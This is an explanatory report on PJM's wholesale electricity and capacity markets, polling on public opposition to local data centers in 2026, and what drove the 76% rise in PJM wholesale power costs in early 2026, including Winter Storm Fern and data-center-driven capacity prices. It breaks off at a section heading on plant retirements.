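# Public opposition to local data centers and rising electricity prices in the PJM region

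## What is PJM, and how can a data center affect other people's electricity bills?

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage power grid and the wholesale electricity markets for more than 67 million people in the eastern United States. According to PJM's *Who We Are*, its territory covers Washington, D.C., and all or parts of 13 states: Delaware, Illinois, Indiana, Kentucky, Maryland, Michigan, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Virginia and West Virginia. In Illinois, for example, PJM covers customers of the utility ComEd, while a different grid operator covers customers of Ameren.

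Data centers are buildings full of computers that store data or run software, including AI models. Developers want to build many more in PJM's territory, and many residents object to having one nearby. Wholesale power there also cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Data centers and households get their electricity through the same wholesale markets, so a new data center can change household bills two states away.

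PJM directs power plants and power lines, all owned by other companies, and adjusts them from moment to moment so that supply matches demand. PJM (2024) compares this to air traffic control, since controllers don't own the planes. PJM also plans new transmission lines and runs the markets in which power plants sell and utilities buy. An independent firm, Monitoring Analytics, reviews those markets and is usually known as the market monitor. Its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) lists the firm's tasks, which include watching for manipulation, flawed rules and sellers with enough market power to push up prices.

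### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a customer is using electricity at a given moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity a customer drawing one megawatt uses in an hour. A data center that draws 100 MW continuously uses 100 MWh every hour and 876,000 MWh in a year. Household bills use the kilowatt-hour, which is a thousandth of a megawatt-hour.

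Over a year, the 100 MW data center uses as much energy as 87,600 homes, or about 70,000 if it runs at 80% of its full draw. This assumes each home uses 10 MWh a year, a round number close to the American average. At a moment when every home has its air conditioner on and is drawing 4 kilowatts, 25,000 homes would match the data center's full draw. Both comparisons are fair, but news stories about data centers seldom specify whether they mean energy use over a year or demand at a single moment. Sherman (2026), writing for the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, compares the largest data centers to a mid-sized city.

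The gap between peak and average demand also matters for the whole grid. PJM lists a peak demand of 165,563 MW and annual energy of about 800 million MWh, which averages roughly 91,000 MW over the year. The region therefore needs far more equipment for its busiest hours than for ordinary ones, and someone has to pay for the extra equipment even though it sits idle most of the time.

### From wholesale costs to the household bill

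Households buy electricity from a local utility or a competing retail supplier, not from PJM. That seller buys the power wholesale. Sherman divides the household's bill into supply (the cost of the electricity itself) and delivery (the cost of getting it to the home). Much of the delivery charge pays for local poles, wires and substations, and does not depend on PJM's markets.

The market monitor adds up what wholesale buyers pay and publishes it as the total cost of wholesale power, in dollars per megawatt-hour ($100 per megawatt-hour is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour). Nearly all of this cost falls into three categories.

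- **Energy** is the electricity that customers actually use. PJM generally calls on the cheaper plants first, and the last plant it needs in a given hour largely determines the price for that hour. A data center that runs day and night pushes PJM further up the list of plants, including in hours when other customers use little.
- **Capacity** is a commitment to be available when the grid needs it. A power plant can make that commitment, and so can a customer who is able to cut use. PJM's *Capacity Market (RPM)* offers the analogy of a shopping mall, which builds enough parking for the Friday after Thanksgiving and leaves many of the spaces empty for the rest of the year.
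- **Transmission** is the cost of the high-voltage lines. Customers across a wide area share much of it, so when a data center needs a new line, other people may pay for part of it.

The usual reason given for paying for capacity separately is that power plants are expensive and slow to build, and the risk that a plant will stand unused discourages investors (Energy News Network, 2013). A capacity payment gives the owner some income for being ready to supply power.

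From January through June 2026, energy made up 63.5% of the total cost of wholesale power, transmission 17.4%, capacity 17.1%, and smaller charges the remaining 2% (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Sherman similarly estimates that capacity accounts for roughly 20% of the supply part of a retail customer's bill. A jump in the capacity price therefore raises household bills by a smaller percentage. For example, if supply were half of a bill and capacity a fifth of supply, a doubling of capacity costs would raise the whole bill by 10%.

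### How a capacity auction works

PJM buys most of its capacity at auction, one delivery year (June 1 to May 31) at a time. PJM's capacity market manual (2026) schedules the main auction for May, three years before the delivery year begins. Recent auctions have run late. The mid-2026 auction took place only about 23 months ahead (PJM, *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report*, 2026), which leaves little time to build a power plant. PJM aims to return to the normal schedule in May 2027 (PJM, *Markets*).

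The process starts with a forecast of peak demand. For the 2029/2030 delivery year, PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) lists a forecast peak of 171,916 MW, 3.6% above the previous year's figure. Because the auction is held years in advance, the forecast has to include future customers, including data centers that developers have proposed but not finished. This has made the forecast contentious. In November 2026, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to delay the next auction, due in December, until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, 2026).

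PJM then converts the forecast into a reliability requirement, the amount of capacity it needs to keep the risk of outages within its standard. The standard is that the region should expect to run short of power no more than once in ten years. The formula is short:

reliability requirement = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × average accreditation factor

The 2028/2029 figures show how it works. PJM forecast a peak of 165,954 MW and set a reserve margin of 20%, so it wanted resources with a combined full output of about 199,000 MW. But plants break down and solar panels produce nothing at night, so PJM credits resources with less than their full output. On average, a megawatt of equipment counted for about 0.78 MW that year. Multiplying it all out gives a requirement of 156,013 MW. That is lower than the forecast peak, which looks like a mistake until one remembers that PJM has already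 discounted these megawatts for the chance that they won't be there. With the 2029/2030 figures, every additional 1,000 MW in the forecast adds about 920 MW to the requirement. (Before the auction, PJM subtracts the share of utilities that have opted out and arranged their own capacity.)

PJM draws the demand curve for capacity itself, under rules that federal regulators approve, whereas in an ordinary market the curve reflects what buyers are willing to pay. PJM bases the curve partly on what a new power plant would cost to build and what the plant could earn by selling energy. The price on the curve is high when capacity falls short of the requirement and declines as capacity grows past it. The PJM manual gives several reasons for using a slope rather than a vertical line at the requirement. Reserves beyond the requirement still reduce the risk of a shortage, a slope makes it harder for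 one large seller to move the price, and steadier prices reduce the risk for investors.

Next, owners of existing power plants in the region must offer them, with some exceptions. Developers of new plants and customers willing to cut their electricity use for pay can choose whether to take part. Each seller names a price in dollars per megawatt-day, meaning dollars per day for each megawatt it commits. PJM can lower the offers for existing plants when their owners have market power.

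PJM accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until it has enough capacity. Every accepted seller is paid the price of the last offer accepted, even if that seller asked for much less, according to a PJM description quoted in Energy Central's *PJM's latest capacity auction*. The whole region usually has one price, but an area may have a higher one if its transmission lines can't bring in enough capacity from outside.

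PJM has also had a temporary price cap and floor since the 2026/2027 delivery year. For 2029/2030, the cap is $337.83 per megawatt-day, or about $123,000 a year for each megawatt, and the floor is $181.91 per megawatt-day. PJM rejects offers above the cap even if it is short of capacity.

Utilities and retail suppliers pay for this capacity according to how much their customers require, and pass the cost on to them. A utility that owns power plants, or has long-term contracts with them, is wholly or partly protected from auction prices.

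### An invented example

Suppose a small region has three power plants. A nuclear plant offers 400 MW at $20 per megawatt-day, a gas plant offers 400 MW at $50, and an old coal plant offers 150 MW at $100. A developer would also build a second gas plant, with 100 MW of capacity, for at least $250. To keep the arithmetic simple, the demand curve is a vertical line at the requirement, meaning the region buys exactly the capacity it requires at any price.

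At first the region needs 900 MW. It takes all of the nuclear and gas plants' capacity and 100 MW from the coal plant, and everyone receives $100. Then a company announces a data center, and the requirement rises to 1,000 MW. The three existing plants can supply only 950 MW, so the region needs part of the new one, and everyone receives $250.

| | Before the data center | With the data center | With the data center and a $200 cap |
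|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 900 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Capacity bought | 900 MW | 1,000 MW | 950 MW |
| Price per megawatt-day | $100 | $250 | $200 |
| Total cost per day | $90,000 | $250,000 | $190,000 |
| Original customers' share | $90,000 | $225,000 | $171,000 |

An 11% increase in the requirement raised the total cost by 178%. Of the extra $160,000 a day, $25,000 is for the data center's own 100 MW, and the other $135,000 comes from the higher price on the 900 MW that the region was already buying. Although the data center pays the same price as everyone else and covers exactly its share of the requirement, the original customers pay two and a half times what they paid before. Most of their money goes to existing plants, such as the nuclear plant, whose owner would have accepted $20 and now receives $250 without building anything.

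Paying each plant only what it asked for would not necessarily save much, because owners would raise their offers toward the price they expected. The high price is also meant to bring in the new gas plant. If developers build more, the price should come down again, but if they can't build in time, customers keep paying the high price and get little new capacity for it.

The price cap in the last column saves the original customers $54,000 a day, but the new plant drops out and the region ends up 50 MW short. Once the price reaches the cap, more forecast demand increases the shortage instead of the price.

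PJM's real demand curve slopes, so PJM would buy a little less capacity as the price rose, and the price would jump less than in the example. How much less depends on how many offers are just above the old price. A new data center barely raises the price when there is plenty of spare capacity at similar prices, but it can raise the price a great deal when spare capacity has run out.

In this example, the forecast alone raised the price, since the data center isn't running yet. If the company later drops its plans, PJM can sell some of the surplus in smaller follow-up auctions before the delivery year starts, but it may not get back what it paid.

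### Who decides what

Local governments control zoning, so a county board or city council usually decides whether a data center may go on a particular piece of land. State utility commissions regulate retail rates, including how a utility divides its costs between households and large customers. State and local authorities also normally approve new transmission lines, according to Resources for the Future's *FERC 101*.

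The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent federal agency, regulates wholesale electricity sales and transmission between states, but it does not regulate retail sales or approve the construction of power plants. NASEO, the association of state energy officials, traces this division to the Federal Power Act of 1935. PJM's auction rules fall under FERC's authority, and PJM needs FERC's approval to change them. PJM also needs approval for new rules for large loads, such as the data center curtailment plans its board proposed in July 2026 (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*).

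The governor of Pennsylvania has no formal power over wholesale prices, but the price cap came out of an agreement between the governor and PJM, which FERC then approved. County boards have no comparable way to influence those prices. A board can refuse a data center because of noise or traffic, but it has no say over the capacity price that its residents pay. FERC, which can change the rules behind that price, can't tell the county what to build.

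## How many Americans oppose a data center near them, and how firm is that view?

In the spring of 2026, about seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their area when a pollster asked them to pick a side, but only about half did when the pollster also offered a neutral answer. Pollsters who repeated their questions later in the year found more opposition.

### The Gallup survey

The figure of 71% opposed comes from Jeffrey Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, which Gallup released on May 13, 2026. Gallup asked whether people would favor or oppose building "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology," and whether strongly or somewhat. Of those polled, 48% were strongly opposed, 23% somewhat opposed, 20% somewhat in favor and 7% strongly in favor, leaving about 2% with no opinion.

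Gallup surveyed 1,000 randomly selected adults from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., according to AI Nexus Daily's *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (2026). Chance can move a result by about 3 percentage points either way in a sample this size, too little to put the majority in doubt. Gallup interviewed them from March 2 to March 18, eight weeks before it published the results. Some respondents may already have noticed higher power bills, but none could have been reacting to the market monitor's May report of a 76% rise in wholesale costs.

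Most Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed a data center near them. They differed mainly in intensity, with 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed. Women (55%) were more likely than men (43%) to be strongly opposed. Total opposition barely varied by age, race, education or income.

Gallup modeled the question on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. In the same March survey, 53% of people opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that opposition has never exceeded 63%. This comparison is more reliable than most between polls because the same people answered both questions, which had parallel wording.

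In an August poll of 2,007 adults by Public First, data centers were the only one of ten kinds of local development with more opponents than supporters, 46% to 26%. Warehouses, which can look much the same from the road, had 44% support and 23% opposition. The results appear in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), published by ITIF, a technology policy think tank that favors building data centers.

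### How much depends on the wording

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center polled at the same time as Gallup but found opposition 22 points lower. According to its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 49% of adults surveyed from February 17 to March 20 opposed new data centers in their area.

The most likely reason is that Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 30% did so, while Gallup offered only four answers, each either for or against. Two other national polls, one from March and one from early April, help test this explanation. Verasight's *More Americans want to limit AI data centers than welcome them* (2026) let people choose between limiting data centers because of the resources they use, welcoming them for the jobs and investment, and "not sure." Change Research's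 *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) surveyed registered voters about construction in their local area.

| Poll (2026) | Oppose | Support | Neither or unsure | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2–18 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| Annenberg, February 17–March 20 | 49% | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| Verasight, March 6–16 | 53% | 25% | 22% | 68% |
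| Change Research, April 3–7 | 65% | 25–26% | 9–10% | about 72% |

Polls put opposition to a local data center at 49% to 71% of all respondents, but the range is only 68% to 72% among those who took a side. Annenberg's result would match Gallup's only if, of the 30% of its respondents who were neutral, about 22 points leaned toward opposition and 6 toward support.

Two polls from the previous winter also suggest that many people who decline to take a side, when given the option, are mild opponents. In December 2025, Change Research found 36% of voters in favor of a local data center and 52% against. About a month later, a Public First poll for POLITICO found similar support, 37%, but only 28% opposition, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*. The other 35% took neither side.

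The neutral option doesn't fully explain the difference between the two polls. People without a firm view who have to choose would normally say they were *somewhat* opposed, so a neutral option should mostly shrink that group. Yet Annenberg's figure for "somewhat oppose" was only 5 points below Gallup's (18% against 23%), while its figure for "strongly oppose" was 17 points lower (31% against 48%). Something else probably made Gallup's respondents more emphatic. Earlier questions in a survey can have this effect, and Gallup also asked the same people how much they worried about the environmental impact of AI data centers. To settle this, a pollster would have to give the two versions of the question to random halves of one sample.

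Gallup's mention of AI probably made little difference to its results. Change Research tested two versions of its question, one that mentioned AI and one that described data centers only as places that store and process data. Opposition to building them nationally was 55% with AI in the question and 51% without it, and the results for local construction were nearly identical between the two versions.

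Distance matters much more. In the same April survey, 53% of voters opposed building data centers in the country, 65% in their local area, and 73% to 74% on property near their home. Gallup asked about data centers "in your area," so respondents had to decide how large that area was. Someone picturing the field behind their house would probably answer differently from someone picturing the far end of the county.

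### How opinion has changed

In March 2025, Change Research found that 51% of voters supported a data center in their local area and 26% opposed one. By April 2026, support had halved and opposition had reached 65%. A 2025 poll by Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, found a nearly even split. A Washington Examiner column that blames misleading claims by opponents reports that, in Heatmap's newer polling, Americans are more willing to accept a coal plant nearby than an AI data center.

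Annenberg has the best evidence on change during 2026. When it repeated its question between June 16 and July 19, opposition had risen from 49% to 61%. Strong opposition accounted for all of the increase, rising from 31% to 44%. Support had fallen from 21% to 14%, and 25% still chose the neutral answer. The two samples were mostly the same people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gives the full results, reports a 12.5-point rise in opposition among the 1,241 people who answered both times, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 16 points, so a change in who answered the survey can't explain the rise.

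Republicans moved at least as much as Democrats in those four months, with opposition rising from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. But Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, reported in July that attitudes had become more partisan as well as more negative over six months. Both groups have clearly turned against data centers, but it is less clear whether the gap between them is growing.

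The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,548 adults from July 20 to August 9, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area. The figure was 54% among Republicans and 68% among Democrats (Pogorelec, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*, 2026). Of the specific effects Pew had also asked about in January, the biggest change was in the share who called data centers mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby, which rose from 30% to 49% (Kennedy, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, 2026). At the end of August, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed construction in their community, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026).

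The autumn polls show lower totals but the same direction. In October, half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). FiftyPlusOne says the January question asked about people's "local area", so a change in wording may explain part of the increase. In the most recent national poll, from November 15 to 17, 57% of likely voters opposed a data center in their community, up from 52% in July, and 35% supported one, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

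Every pollster cited here that asked about local data centers more than once found opposition rising. Gallup found 71% opposed in March and Rasmussen found 57% in November, but this does not show that opposition fell, because the two firms asked different questions of different groups. Gallup has not published a second result.

### Virginia, Pennsylvania and other PJM states

About a fifth of Americans live in PJM's territory, so Gallup's sample would include only about 200 PJM residents. Gallup didn't publish a result for that group, and any such result would have a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so state polls are more useful here.

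The best state polling comes from Virginia, which also has the densest cluster of data centers in the world. The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School interviewed 1,101 registered voters there from March 26 to 31, 2026. Only 35% said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, down from 69% in 2023 (Halper, Clement and colleagues, *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*). Among Democrats, the figure fell by 44 points, to 28%. In another Virginia poll, by the firm PPP, 65% opposed a *large* data center, the Augusta Free Press reported.

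Support was high before this decline. Virginia already had many data centers in 2023, and at least some Virginians knew about the industry. Support fell while the industry was growing quickly, but the poll can't separate the effect of new buildings from that of news coverage and political campaigns.

Six in ten likely voters in Pennsylvania don't want the United States to build data centers for AI, according to an August poll of 760 likely voters by The Inquirer (2026), The New York Times and Siena University. Just over half of Republicans were in favor. The question was about the whole country, and Change Research's results suggest that more people would have been opposed if it had been about their own area.

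A Caltech survey found overwhelming support in Maryland for a state or national ban on data centers. Support was also high in Virginia and Ohio, but less lopsided. Some respondents gave contradictory answers, apparently without realizing that a ban would also rule out a data center in their own county. The level of support may therefore overstate how many people have thought through what a ban would do.

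### How firm is the opposition?

Gallup found 48% of respondents strongly opposed in March, Annenberg found 44% in the summer and Rasmussen found 38% in November. In June, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults a question close to Gallup's, but listed "no opinion" as an answer. Its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found about 65% opposed, including 45% strongly opposed. A large share of opponents thus hold the view strongly, or at least choose the strongest answer available.

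Individual answers are less stable than those totals suggest. Annenberg compared each person's answers in the two surveys and found a correlation of 0.55 on data centers, compared with 0.64 on how AI will affect the country. The correlation would be 1 if everyone had kept the same view or shifted by the same amount, so some people must have moved much further than others, or in the opposite direction. Some of this apparent movement is noise, since people sometimes answer the same question differently even when their views haven't changed.

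Many people also know little about data centers. In June, few Americans said they knew a lot about them, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), and in Pew's summer survey 12% had not heard of them at all. More information would not necessarily win people over. In January, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, according to the Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026). But people who already dislike data centers may follow the news about them more closely.

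The National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate a company would have to offer every resident to change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% of these non-supporters, or about 18% of all adults surveyed, wanted more than $1 million. The offer was hypothetical and respondents had no reason to keep their figures low, so the exact amounts mean little. The answers do suggest that most non-supporters would consider a deal and that a sizable minority would not.

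Support can also be weak. In POLITICO's January poll, nearly a third of the people who favored a local data center would change their minds if it cost local households $5 a month, FiftyPlusOne reported.

#### Is this really about AI?

People who oppose local data centers don't seem to be doing so to express a view about AI. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition rose by 12 points, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference within the margin of error. Heavy users of AI were much more optimistic about it than nonusers but nearly as likely to oppose a local data center (60% versus 64%).

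According to ITIF, a Public First poll found that people favored building more data centers in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%, but were split on building them to train AI models, with 31% in favor and 33% against. The National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but treat a data center as a stand-in for the AI industry.

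These findings can be reconciled, because distrust of AI may help explain why opposition is high without explaining why it rose in 2026. People who already disliked AI may have learned during the year that it runs in data centers. Pogorelec notes that the share of people in Pew's surveys who had heard a lot about data centers rose from 25% to 35% between January and the summer. Also, Annenberg's question was about AI's effect on the country over ten years, and someone could expect that effect to be good and still distrust the companies involved.

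#### From a national poll to a county hearing

These polls asked about data centers in general rather than a particular project. A real proposal has a site, an owner, a source of water and a promised tax payment, and any of these can change people's minds. In the PPP poll of Virginia, 54% said they would be more likely to support a project that had to protect water and land, according to the Augusta Free Press. The Rainey Center, an advocacy group, found that voters became more favorable after hearing about local jobs and community funds. Such surveys probably overstate the effect of these messages, because respondents don't hear opposing arguments at the same time, as they would at a public hearing.

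National and state averages are also a poor guide to opinion in any one county. Even in 2023, when 69% of Virginia voters were comfortable with a local data center, the figure ranged from 58% in the outer suburbs of Northern Virginia to 79% in the west of the state, according to Cardinal News (2026). The 2026 poll by the Post and the Schar School included only 160 voters from Loudoun County, which has more data centers than any other county in the country, so a result for Loudoun could be off by about 8 points in either direction.

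Because county polls are expensive, Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, instead had AI models play 1,000 residents of Taylor County, Texas, and asked them about a hypothetical 100 MW data center. The simulated residents' ages, incomes and other traits were drawn to match census data. About 54% were neutral and 44% positive, so at most about 2% were opposed, far below the opposition found in any 2026 poll of real people.

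## What made PJM wholesale power cost 76% more in early 2026?

High energy prices during a very cold January caused most of the increase. Capacity accounted for about a quarter of it, and the market monitor attributes more than half of recent capacity costs to data centers. By March, energy cost about the same as a year earlier, and capacity made up almost all of the remaining increase.

The total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose 76%, from $77.78 per megawatt-hour in January through March 2025 to $136.53 in the same months of 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics' April *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Customers also used 3.1% more electricity, so their combined bill rose 81%, from $16.1 billion to $29.1 billion.

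| Dollars per megawatt-hour | January | February | March | Whole quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, 2025 | $92.97 | $70.82 | $65.84 | $77.78 |
| Total cost, 2026 | $192.63 | $120.17 | $84.85 | $136.53 |
| Increase | $99.66 | $49.35 | $19.01 | $58.75 |
| – from energy | $85.11 | $34.29 | $0.73 | $42.89 |
| – from capacity | $12.57 | $13.51 | $16.98 | $14.21 |
| – from transmission | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.93 | $0.94 |
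| – from smaller charges | $0.73 | $1.00 | $0.38 | $0.71 |

Over the whole quarter, energy accounts for 73% of the increase, capacity for 24% and transmission for less than 2%. But energy's share fell from 85% in January to 4% in March, while capacity's share went from 13% to 89%. January alone accounts for $8 billion of the extra $13 billion that customers paid. (The monitor later lowered its January total to $191.00.)

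### Why energy was so expensive in January

Winter Storm Fern hit PJM's territory from January 23 to 26, and the region had temperatures of 10°F or below between January 22 and 30, according to *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation of the market monitor's analysis. Cold weather increases demand for electricity and makes it more expensive to generate. Households burn more natural gas for heat, which leaves less for power plants, and some gas wells freeze.

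Frozen wells and full pipelines pushed regional gas prices as high as $282 per million British thermal units (MMBtu), according to CBRE's *U.S. Winter Storm Fern* (2026). At that price, a plant that needs 8 MMBtu to generate a megawatt-hour would spend $2,256 on fuel, compared with $40 at $5 per MMBtu. Few plants are likely to have paid nearly that much, but a handful with expensive gas can set the power price for everyone.

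Plant owners also bought most of their gas at short notice. Monitoring Analytics' August *Market Monitor Report* (2026) uses records from 86 companies with gas-burning plants. Before the storm, these companies had arranged only 24% of their gas purchases for January 24 to 31. They bought 69% the day before they needed it.

PJM scheduled some plants early because it was not sure they could start in the cold or get fuel. When a plant runs on PJM's instructions and the market price doesn't cover its costs, PJM makes up the difference with a payment called uplift. Uplift totaled about $798 million from January 24 to February 1, according to preliminary PJM figures reported by the Cape Gazette, a Delaware newspaper. The last days of January were warmer than PJM had expected, and schools and offices closed, but January 29 and 30 still rank among PJM's ten highest winter peaks.

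The real-time price of energy, the price at the moment of use, rose by $35.37 per megawatt-hour (68%) in the first quarter, according to Monitoring Analytics' press release *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (May 14, 2026). The market monitor estimates that fuel and related supplies account for $14.92 of the increase (42%), penalties for overloaded transmission lines for $9.73 (28%), and sellers' market power for $3.56 (10%). Buyers arrange most of their energy a day ahead, at prices that rose by more ($42.06), so these percentages are only a rough guide to the energy part of the total.

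#### Penalties for overloaded lines

The transmission penalties work as a form of shortage pricing for transmission and don't correspond to anything a power plant spent. When a line reaches its limit, PJM normally turns some plants down and others up until less power flows through it. If no available plant can relieve the line, PJM may let the flow exceed the limit. A penalty, normally $2,000 per megawatt-hour, then sets the value of space on that line and feeds into the price of power in the affected areas.

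In the first half of 2026, PJM's 500-kilovolt lines, among its largest, were over their limits in 8,920 pricing intervals, up from 1,865 a year earlier. Most of these violations happened during the storm. In 95% of them, PJM had first lowered the line's limit in its software, which triggered the penalty. PJM typically lowers a limit by 5%. Monitoring Analytics considers 94% of the penalties caused by lowered limits incorrect and wants PJM to stop lowering limits without a supporting analysis. Grid operators have good reason to want a safety margin during a storm, but that margin may still be a poor basis for setting prices.

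A lot of money depends on this dispute. In the first half of the year, the penalties added more to the real-time price than fuel did. They accounted for $3.9 billion of the $8.9 billion increase in the cost of energy at real-time prices. By comparison, the monitor's estimate of what data centers added to capacity costs works out to about $4.5 billion over the same six months.

#### Did data centers make energy more expensive?

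Data centers almost certainly contributed to the increase, but it is not clear by how much. Average demand from all customers was about 2,950 MW higher than in the first quarter of 2025, partly because of the weather and partly because of data centers. On a mild day, PJM can meet that much extra demand from plants that cost little more to run than the ones already operating. During the storm, it had to use far more expensive plants, and generation from oil rose 43% over the quarter. A data center therefore raises prices much more in a cold snap than in an ordinary week.

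Some direct evidence also comes from later in the spring, when power lines in Data Center Alley, the cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia, exceeded their limits for several hours on May 26.

Manipulation by power companies does not seem to have been a major cause. The monitor found that some plants charged high markups, but judged the energy market competitive overall in the first quarter. It reached the same conclusion about the first nine months of the year in a November 12 release.

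### Why capacity cost five times as much

The capacity part of the total rose from $3.57 to $17.78 per megawatt-hour. Almost all of that increase came on June 1, 2025, when a new delivery year began. Capacity rose from $4.16 in May to $18.12 in June. PJM had set the new price in a July 2024 auction, so the winter of 2026 did not affect it. Monitoring Analytics noted in its annual report that from that June, capacity cost more than transmission for the first time since 2019.

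| Delivery year | Price for most of PJM, per megawatt-day | Total charges | Data center load in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | not estimated |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/2029 | at the cap | $16.4 billion | 21,470 MW |

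The price rose more than ninefold in a single auction and has been at the cap in every auction since. In *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal*, EPSA, the trade association of power suppliers, interprets the 2026/2027 price as a sign that the region needs more investment in power plants. Despite the high prices, PJM still bought about 6.5 gigawatts (6,500 MW) less than its reliability requirement for 2027/2028, and about 6.8 gigawatts less for 2028/2029. These shortfalls mean the risk of outages is higher than PJM's standard allows, though outages may still be unlikely.

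After the latest auction, Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the current system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity" and warned of an "intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). It is hard to tell whether she is right, because the price cap reduces the reward for building and recent auctions have left developers little time to build.

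#### Capacity was unusually cheap before

The increase of nearly 400% in capacity costs looks less extreme over a longer period. Capacity cost $3.65 per megawatt-hour in 2024, the lowest of any year since 2006, according to CAPS's *PJM Wholesale Cost Updates Based on IMM Data* (2026), prepared for a group of state consumer advocates. From 2008 to 2022, the yearly average ranged from $7.51 to $14.18. The average for the first half of 2026, $19.84, is 40% above the previous record. It is also more than five times the 2024 figure, partly because the 2024 cost was so low.

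The timing of the price change also affects the annual comparisons. The change came in June 2025, so the higher prices are included in the first quarter of 2026 but not the first quarter of 2025. In July, when both years' figures included the higher prices, capacity cost only 11% more than a year earlier, while energy cost 39% more. For January through July, the total was $116.53 per megawatt-hour, up 46.5%.

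### How much of the capacity cost is due to data centers?

To estimate how much data centers add to the cost of each auction, the market monitor removes their load from the forecast, which lowers the reliability requirement, and recalculates the price and total charges. It attributes the difference between the actual and recalculated charges to data centers.

Monitoring Analytics' July *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest capacity auction, or 38.2%, to data centers. Over the last four auctions, the amount attributed to data centers is $29.4 billion, or 46.2% of the charges. Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that those charges totaled $63.6 billion.

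The share attributed to data centers was lower in the latest auction (38%) than in the previous three (49%), even though the forecast included more data centers. The price cap is a likely reason. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand from data centers increases the shortage instead of the price, and the dollar figures don't include that effect.

These estimates have to be in dollars per megawatt-hour to be compared with the 76% increase. The monitor puts the total cost of wholesale power for the first half of 2026 at $114.50 per megawatt-hour with the data center effect and $103.40 without it. The difference, $11.11 before rounding, is a 10.7% increase from the lower figure. The monitor reports a 9.7% increase, which is the difference as a share of the higher figure. Neither percentage is comparable with the 76%, which measures the change from one year to the next.

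A rough calculation can answer the question for the first quarter. Capacity cost $19.61 per megawatt-hour in the first half of the year, and $11.11 is 57% of that. If the same share applied in the first quarter, data centers added about $10 to the total through the capacity market, which is 17% of the $58.75 increase. The share varies widely by month:

- In January, data centers' effect on capacity was about 9% of the increase.
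- In February, it was about 20%.
- In March, it was about 62%.

Data centers added a similar amount in each month, but their share was small in January because the storm had made everything else so expensive. The March figure best shows how much they contribute in a month of ordinary weather.

#### What the estimate leaves out

The monitor's figures cover only the capacity market, so they leave out any effect of data centers on energy or transmission prices. Utility Dive (2026) pointed this out when it reported that data centers made up 9% of the wholesale cost through July. The 17% figure therefore probably understates their full effect on the first quarter. Transmission can't change the estimate much, since transmission costs rose by only 94 cents, but energy could, since energy costs rose by almost $43.

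The estimate covers existing data centers as well as future ones, so the effect of new data centers alone would be smaller. Of the 7,927 MW of data center load forecast for 2025/2026, 4,654 MW was on top of what was already in PJM's ordinary forecast.

There is more uncertainty in the imagined auction itself. If data centers had never been in the forecast and prices had stayed low, some existing plants might have closed, which would have pushed the price back up. The monitor also wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction. An estimate by someone with no preferred remedy would therefore be useful, though the monitor's preference is no reason to dismiss its arithmetic.

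### Other causes of high capacity prices

The monitor notes that data centers did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs. Without them, capacity would have cost about $8.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, which is within the normal range for 2008 to 2022 but more than twice the 2024 level. Other causes would therefore have ended the period of very cheap capacity, but data centers raised the cost from a fairly ordinary level to a record.

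#### Plant retirements and slow construction

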